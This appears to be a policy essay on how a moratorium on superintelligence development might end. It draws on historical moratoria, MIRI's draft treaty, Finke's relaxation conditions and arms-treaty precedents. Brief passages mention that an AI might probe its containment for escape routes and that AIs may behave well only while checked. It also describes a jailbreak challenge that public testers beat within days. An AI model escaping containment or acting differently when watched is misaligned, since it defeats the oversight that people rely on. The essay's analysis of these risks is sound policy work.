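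All three stops that had a fixed duration exceeded it, which fits Barnett's prediction that a temporary halt to AI would last longer than intended. Three of the stops ended when people accepted procedural rules that did not depend on an answer to the original question about risk.

These six cases are famous, so they are not a representative sample. Historians rarely write about moratoria that expired on time and changed nothing, or about most of those that people called for and nobody observed, such as the Future of Life Institute's six-month pause. Scientists called more than once for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, and people remember those calls mainly because He Jiankui disregarded the concerns behind them. The cases also influenced one another. Berg's committee gave later biologists a model, and everyone who discussed nuclear testing in 1992 knew what had happened in 1961.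 The table therefore doesn't show how likely a halt to AI is to end in a given way. The cases are more useful for the reasons they ended as they did, some of which also apply to AI.

### What carries over to AI

A small field is easier to stop. The Asilomar organisers could gather a large part of theirs in one room, and most of the scientists depended on the same few funders and journals. In 1958 only three governments had tested nuclear weapons. But France, which was outside the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet government used the French tests as one of its excuses for resuming. The United States and China could stop most frontier AI development between them, just as two superpowers did most of the nuclear testing, but a third country that continued could give either of them a similar excuse to resume.

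Fear of new nuclear powers also helped bring about the 1963 treaty. Kennedy feared a world of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s and was especially worried about China, while the Soviets worried about West Germany. Both thought a test ban would make it harder for others to catch up. Washington and Beijing might share a similar interest in keeping superintelligence from everyone else, even if they didn't trust each other. The treaty didn't stop China, which tested a bomb in 1964.

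AI's military value makes the biological examples less reassuring than they look. Few governments in 1974 thought they would lose a war because their biologists waited a few months, and the Soviet Union, which saw a use for the new methods, didn't wait. It began a secret programme in the 1970s to apply genetic engineering to weapons, although it had joined a treaty banning biological weapons. Finke cites Boris Yeltsin's later admission of the violation. The claim that everyone observed the Berg letter is therefore safe only for open science. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for superintelligence here, and the military on both sides pushed for tests throughout the moratorium. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported even the partial ban only after Kennedy had met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring.

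The precedents help least with commercial pressure. When the Asilomar participants met, nobody had yet found a practical use for recombinant DNA, and the first company built on it opened a year later. Bomb testing earned the laboratories their budgets but had no customers. Whaling was an industry, but a declining one, and most of the countries that voted against it had no whalers left to protect. Even then, Norway, Japan and Iceland found ways to keep hunting. No past moratorium has required an industry to give up returns on investments close to as large as those AI companies are now making. Unlike the whalers, who had nothing else to sell, AI companies could at least keep selling their existing models under a halt on MIRI's terms.

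Outsiders can detect most nuclear explosions within hours, but countries still dispute whether small ones have taken place, 65 years after the Geneva talks failed over them. American officials accuse Russia and China of secret low-yield tests. Both countries deny this, and some experts doubt it. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of such tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the accusation against China. Decoupling means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Critics of the 1958 moratorium had devised elaborate schemes like this for evading a ban.

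A training run is harder to detect than a nuclear test because it produces no signal that distant seismometers could pick up. Inspectors would have to count chips and watch data centres, which would require the kind of access Khrushchev refused. Better detection wouldn't have saved the 1958 moratorium, though, because the Soviet Union announced on the radio that it would resume testing. Inspectors might have noticed the months of preparation at the test sites, but the moratorium didn't forbid preparation. Under an AI halt, a government could similarly collect chips and methods without breaking a limit on training, unless the agreement also covered both, as MIRI's draft does.

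In 1962, Kennedy made the argument about nuclear testing that people who want a slowdown now make about alignment. He told Americans that scientists had analysed the data from their last atmospheric tests over and over and could learn no more from it without new tests. Stockpile stewardship later showed that scientists could learn a great deal without explosions, but they were studying weapons that already existed and had the records of a thousand tests. Nobody would trust a radically new design on simulation alone. Similarly, researchers who spent a halt studying today's models might come to understand them very well and still have doubts about the next generation.

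The biologists had an easier task. Berg's committee had allowed the moratorium to end once the hazards were better understood or once there were adequate ways to contain the molecules. The Asilomar participants chose containment, which didn't require them to know how dangerous the molecules were. They could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory without making anything dangerous. The nearest equivalent in AI is the control research that Plan A relies on, which developers can begin on existing models. But a bacterium can't study its containment for ways to escape, as an AI might, and the most likely result of a misjudged experiment was an outbreak that doctors could have fought. People who want a long halt to AI think the world might not recover from the first serious mistake, so they are unlikely to accept containment as enough.

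## Whether a halt needs its exit conditions written in advance

When Berg's committee asked for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, it named a broad condition for ending it and left the details to a meeting seven months later. MIRI's draft would do much the same for AI, but the details might stay open for decades.

Some people who want a controlled slowdown consider the lack of an exit plan a serious flaw. Larsen said in the online discussion of the draft that MIRI's researchers had no good exit plan, because their agreement would slow down the research that could end the halt. A defender of the draft answered that the agreement sets up an international body, which could judge credible safety cases when people brought them. He thought any more specific plan would be largely made up, and that people who know more should decide later. He also denied that Plan A, the AI Futures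 Project's scenario, was more specific. He has a point, because in that scenario people hand over power when they are very sure that the AIs are aligned, and nobody has written down what would make them sure.

The two sides also disagree about what the test should be. Larsen would accept a safety case based on control, but MIRI's researchers doubt that such a case would be enough for AIs able to do the hardest research. If the treaty included a test, supporters of a halt would have to settle this disagreement before anyone signed.

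### What the drafts and the public statement provide

MIRI's agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. In the explanation that accompanies the agreement, they list conditions for lifting the limits, such as a record of success in alignment research and a single monitored project. Leaders could add others, such as a remedy for mass unemployment. The agreement's articles on revision and duration include none of these conditions.

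Under those articles, the executive council could amend the agreement by consensus and would hold a review conference with all members every three years. Other members could suggest changes, but the council could ignore them. Since the council would begin with only the United States and China, either could keep the halt in place by withholding its consent.

A country could withdraw from the agreement if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The halt could still be enforced against it afterwards, because other countries could sabotage or bomb its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

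An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared as an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It let a 15-member council change the limit on training by majority vote if members failed to reach consensus within 24 hours. The draft includes no shared plan for resuming AI development because, according to the annotations, agreeing on one would be an extra difficult step, and leaders could negotiate joint investments in such a plan separately.

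Campaigners have proposed even briefer exit conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had gathered 71,390 signatures, names only broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in as conditions for lifting a ban. The short text attracted people who agree on little else. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, a pioneer of AI research, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, among the signatories.

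The organisers didn't define either condition. They could have named a survey of scientists and a percentage, or listed the countries whose public would count. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites their polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. If 64% is strong support for a ban, the same share might be enough to lift it, but a government that wanted to keep the ban could ask for more. The statement also asks for a ban "not lifted before" both conditions hold, but doesn't commit anyone to lifting it once they do.

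### Finke's seven types of condition

Finke examined this question in a paper for a workshop in Seoul in July 2026. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used in training, that some weaker states have stayed out, and that members can't switch off each other's chips. Members would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. He uses "relaxation condition" to mean a test that, once met, raises the cap. He expects a series of gradual increases.

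Finke compares seven types of condition by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition reflects the real risk, even when companies try to meet it without making AI safer and others try to prolong the halt after the danger has passed. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves governments to decide, and precedent is whether it has worked in earlier treaties. He suggests ranking accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

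| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
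| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke doesn't add up the grades, but if high counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, and the criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points out of 30. The absence of incidents comes second with 21. That score is too high, because years without incidents under a cap are poor evidence of safety. Finke also warns that someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause incidents on purpose. One database lists 370 AI incidents for 2025, so a condition of no incidents might never be met.

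Preparedness means alignment research and society's ability to withstand what AI does, such as cyberattacks and job losses. It is a good criterion because it is closest to what people want to know, but someone has to turn it into a test. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, but they might disagree with the council about which dangers matter or how cautious to be. Or they could give the council a list of problems to certify as solved, modelled on the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. That question is narrower and easier to judge, but the list could turn out to be wrong.

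Finke describes a 2025 experiment that shows how a test can mislead. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system answer ten harmful requests, and nobody found a method that worked on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such methods within five days. If a treaty had made the first test its condition for raising the cap, a government would have raised the cap before those methods were found.

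Finke therefore recommends no particular technical test. He would set up an organisation to propose the conditions within five years, while the cap was in force. Its proposals would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and would need the members' approval. If the members couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The plan resembles the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer and left the limits on damaging chemicals to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke, however, would set the limits first and the terms for loosening them later.

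A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre to date took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it. MIRI's 12-month notice period instead gives other countries time to make sure that the departing state can't race. A shorter notice period therefore helps members respond to outsiders but gives them less protection from each other.

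The plan is weakest when its members disagree, because a government that wanted to race could reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire.

### How arms treaties handled their endings

Finke examined eight treaties and found none that states when its purpose has been achieved and it should end. They mostly set out how long they last and how a member may leave. The table gives the terms of four that he discusses and of New START, which replaced START.

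| Treaty | Duration | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, signed 1922 | Until the end of 1936, then until a member ended it | Two years, without a reason | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force 1970 | 25 years, then a conference on extending it | Three months, with reasons | Members made it permanent in 1995. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
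| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed 1972 | Unlimited | Six months, with reasons | The United States left in 2002 |
| START, in force 1994 | 15 years, with possible five-year extensions | Six months, with reasons | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START, in force 2011 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months, with reasons | Expired in February 2026 |

Finke's account differs from the treaty record in places. He gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three. He writes that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the Washington treaty lasted less than 15 years. He also writes that the United States and Russia renewed New START a month before it would have expired in 2021, but they did so two days before.

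The Washington treaty is the best example of what a known end date can do. It limited the size and number of battleships, and its members stopped building new ones almost entirely. Once Japan gave notice, everyone knew when the limits would end. Japanese designers had started work in 1934 on the Yamato class, the largest battleships ever built and far over the treaty's size limit. Britain began two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. These governments had other reasons to rearm, so the end date didn't cause the race, but it let them plan for it.

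No arms race followed when START expired in 2009 without a replacement. The United States and Russia promised to keep to its spirit, but they had no legal right to inspect each other's nuclear forces until New START took effect 14 months later. The gap was tolerable because neither country could have gained a decisive advantage in that time. In AI, 14 months might be long enough to train several generations of models.

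Treaty clauses that allow withdrawal only over extraordinary events haven't stopped governments that wanted to leave, because the departing state decides which events count. In 2001 President Bush justified leaving the ABM treaty by the threat of missiles from terrorists and hostile states. Russia objected but couldn't keep the United States in. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, suspended the decision one day before it took effect, and claimed in 2003 that it needed only one more day's notice. Many NPT members still don't recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

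The NPT's rule for the end of its first 25 years is the most useful precedent. It required the members to choose, by majority, between making the treaty permanent and extending it for one or more fixed periods, so they could not choose to let it expire. A government that disliked the treaty could still withdraw, but it couldn't end everyone else's obligations by refusing to agree to an extension.

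### An illustration of when a government would leave

A simple model makes it easier to see why the expected ending affects behaviour long before it arrives. A government stays in the halt if

*v* × *n* + *E* > *G*

*v* is the value to the government of one more year of restraint, *n* is the number of years it expects the halt to continue, *E* is the expected value of how the halt ends, and *G* is the gain from leaving now. Finke suggests that someone could model governments this way, but his own analysis is verbal. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

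Suppose a year of restraint is worth 4 points. Ending the halt with rules that everyone accepts is worth 20, and ending it in an open race is worth −10. Leaving now, before rivals are ready, is worth 5.

| How the government expects the halt to end | *E* | When it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date, followed by a race | −10 | With 3¾ years to go |
| In agreed rules, for certain | 20 | It would stay to the end |
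| By a vote it has a 60% chance of losing, which it considers as bad as a race | 2 | Nine months before the vote |

A fixed date is worse than it looks in the table, because a rival can do the same calculation. If a halt has five years to run and each side expects the other to leave with 3¾ years to go, both expect only 15 months of restraint. Those 15 months are worth 5 points, which is too little to make up for the race that follows, so both would leave at once.

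A government could also stay in the agreement while preparing for the race that would follow it, improving its chances at everyone else's expense. Finke therefore thinks the limits might have to become stricter if developers expected the agreement to lapse. Governments would gain much less by preparing if the halt ended in rules that raised the cap by the same small step for everyone and kept inspectors in the data centres. A country with a secret stock of chips would then have nowhere to use them legally. Some governments would prepare anyway, in case the rules broke down.

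Vague exit conditions make governments fear that the halt will end too soon or last too long. Under the 15-member council in MIRI's earlier draft, eight members could have raised the cap while the United States or China still thought it unsafe. A government that expected this would start planning to leave before the vote, as in the last row of the table. Requiring unanimity removes that danger but lets one government keep the halt from ending. Suppose a government becomes convinced that AI is safe, so that it loses 2 points of benefits for each further year of the halt instead of gaining 4 points. It would still wait up to seven and a half years for agreed rules, but if it expected a rival to keep using its veto for ten years, it would leave now.

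MIRI's withdrawal terms change the other side of the inequality. A country that had to surrender its chips and might have its data centres bombed would gain nothing by leaving. If *G* fell below −10, a government would stay until the last day even if it was certain that a race would follow. This deterrent depends on whether other countries would carry out the threat, and attacking the United States or China would risk a nuclear war. For those two countries, how they expect the halt to end probably matters more than the penalty.

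The model leaves out governments' uncertainty about these values and the chance that a new leader will see them very differently. It also treats both sides as equally far from superintelligence, but the side that is ahead would gain more by leaving the halt first.

### A test, a judge, research money and a default

A government deciding whether to sign MIRI's draft treaty, or whether to stay in it, mostly needs to know how the decision to end the halt will be made. The treaty could specify that process even though, as the draft's defenders rightly say, nobody can write the final test for superintelligence today.

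The treaty could list the dangers that any exit test must cover, as Finke proposes, and require a new version of the test every few years. Governments could also practise by easing the limits in small steps. Under MIRI's cap, the first increases would allow only models much weaker than those already in use, so an early mistake would probably do little harm. That would stop being true once better training methods had closed the gap.

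Experts could report publicly on whether the test had been met, and governments could then decide whether to raise the cap. A government that refused would have to say which finding it disputed, which would make a purely self-interested veto more embarrassing. Under Finke's variation, an agreed subset of members would decide. This would suit the smaller members less, but it would prevent any one of them from blocking the outcome.

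MIRI's earlier draft made contributions to alignment research voluntary. The later draft describes, in an appendix labelled hypothetical, a stage in which the world would direct its capacity to the problems blocking safe superintelligence. A binding budget and a list of permitted experiments for work towards the test would answer much of Larsen's objection. They would also give researchers a reason to support the halt, as stockpile stewardship gave the American weapons laboratories a reason to support a halt to nuclear testing.

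A halt needs a default outcome in case governments cannot agree on whether to end it. Finke's agreement would expire, which rewards a government for refusing every proposal. MIRI's would continue indefinitely, which rewards a government that wants to block AI for reasons other than safety. The NPT's method avoids both extremes. The cap could stay in force for, say, three more years after a failed vote, with a fresh assessment before the next vote. This still favours caution, as it should, because a mistaken restart would be harder to undo than a mistaken extension.

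The endgames differ a good deal in how easily a treaty could include these things.

| Endgame | Test | Judge | Work to fund | Likely default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled slowdown | A safety case for each step | The governments that set the ceiling | Control and alignment research on the latest AIs | The ceiling stays where it is |
| Smarter humans | None yet for sound judgment | Unclear, since others may be unable to check the new researchers' work | Reproductive biology, decades ahead | The halt runs for a generation |
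| One international project | Easy to verify that it exists, but not that its AI is safe | The member governments | A secure laboratory and its staff | Everyone else stays under the ban |
| A different kind of AI | Proofs for narrow tasks, measured error rates for a guard | Outside experts who can repeat the checks | Formal mathematics and one large, guarded training run | Tools remain legal and dangerous agents don't |
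| No planned return | None | None | None | The halt continues |

The controlled slowdown fits a treaty best, because it already consists of small decisions with an obvious default. Its weakness is that the test may be inaccurate, since the AIs may behave well only while people are checking them. A different kind of AI offers the most trustworthy test, but only for systems that do narrow jobs, so a proof that a hospital cart is safe would not help anyone decide whether to lift the ban on agents.

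Human enhancement is the hardest exit condition to write down in advance. A treaty could specify how many enhanced researchers there must be and how well they must score on reasoning tests, but meeting those thresholds wouldn't show that their solution to alignment was right. Governments would eventually need the same kind of safety case they would need without enhancement, though more capable researchers would write it. Enhancement is therefore more useful as work to fund during a halt than as a condition for ending one.

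Even a permanent ban needs withdrawal terms, though it needs no conditions for relaxing it. International law allows a country to leave a treaty that has no exit clause only in limited circumstances, for example if the other members consent or if conditions have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks a country outside the treaty catching up in AI might count as such a change, but this would be open to dispute. A government that couldn't predict the outcome might prefer not to sign.
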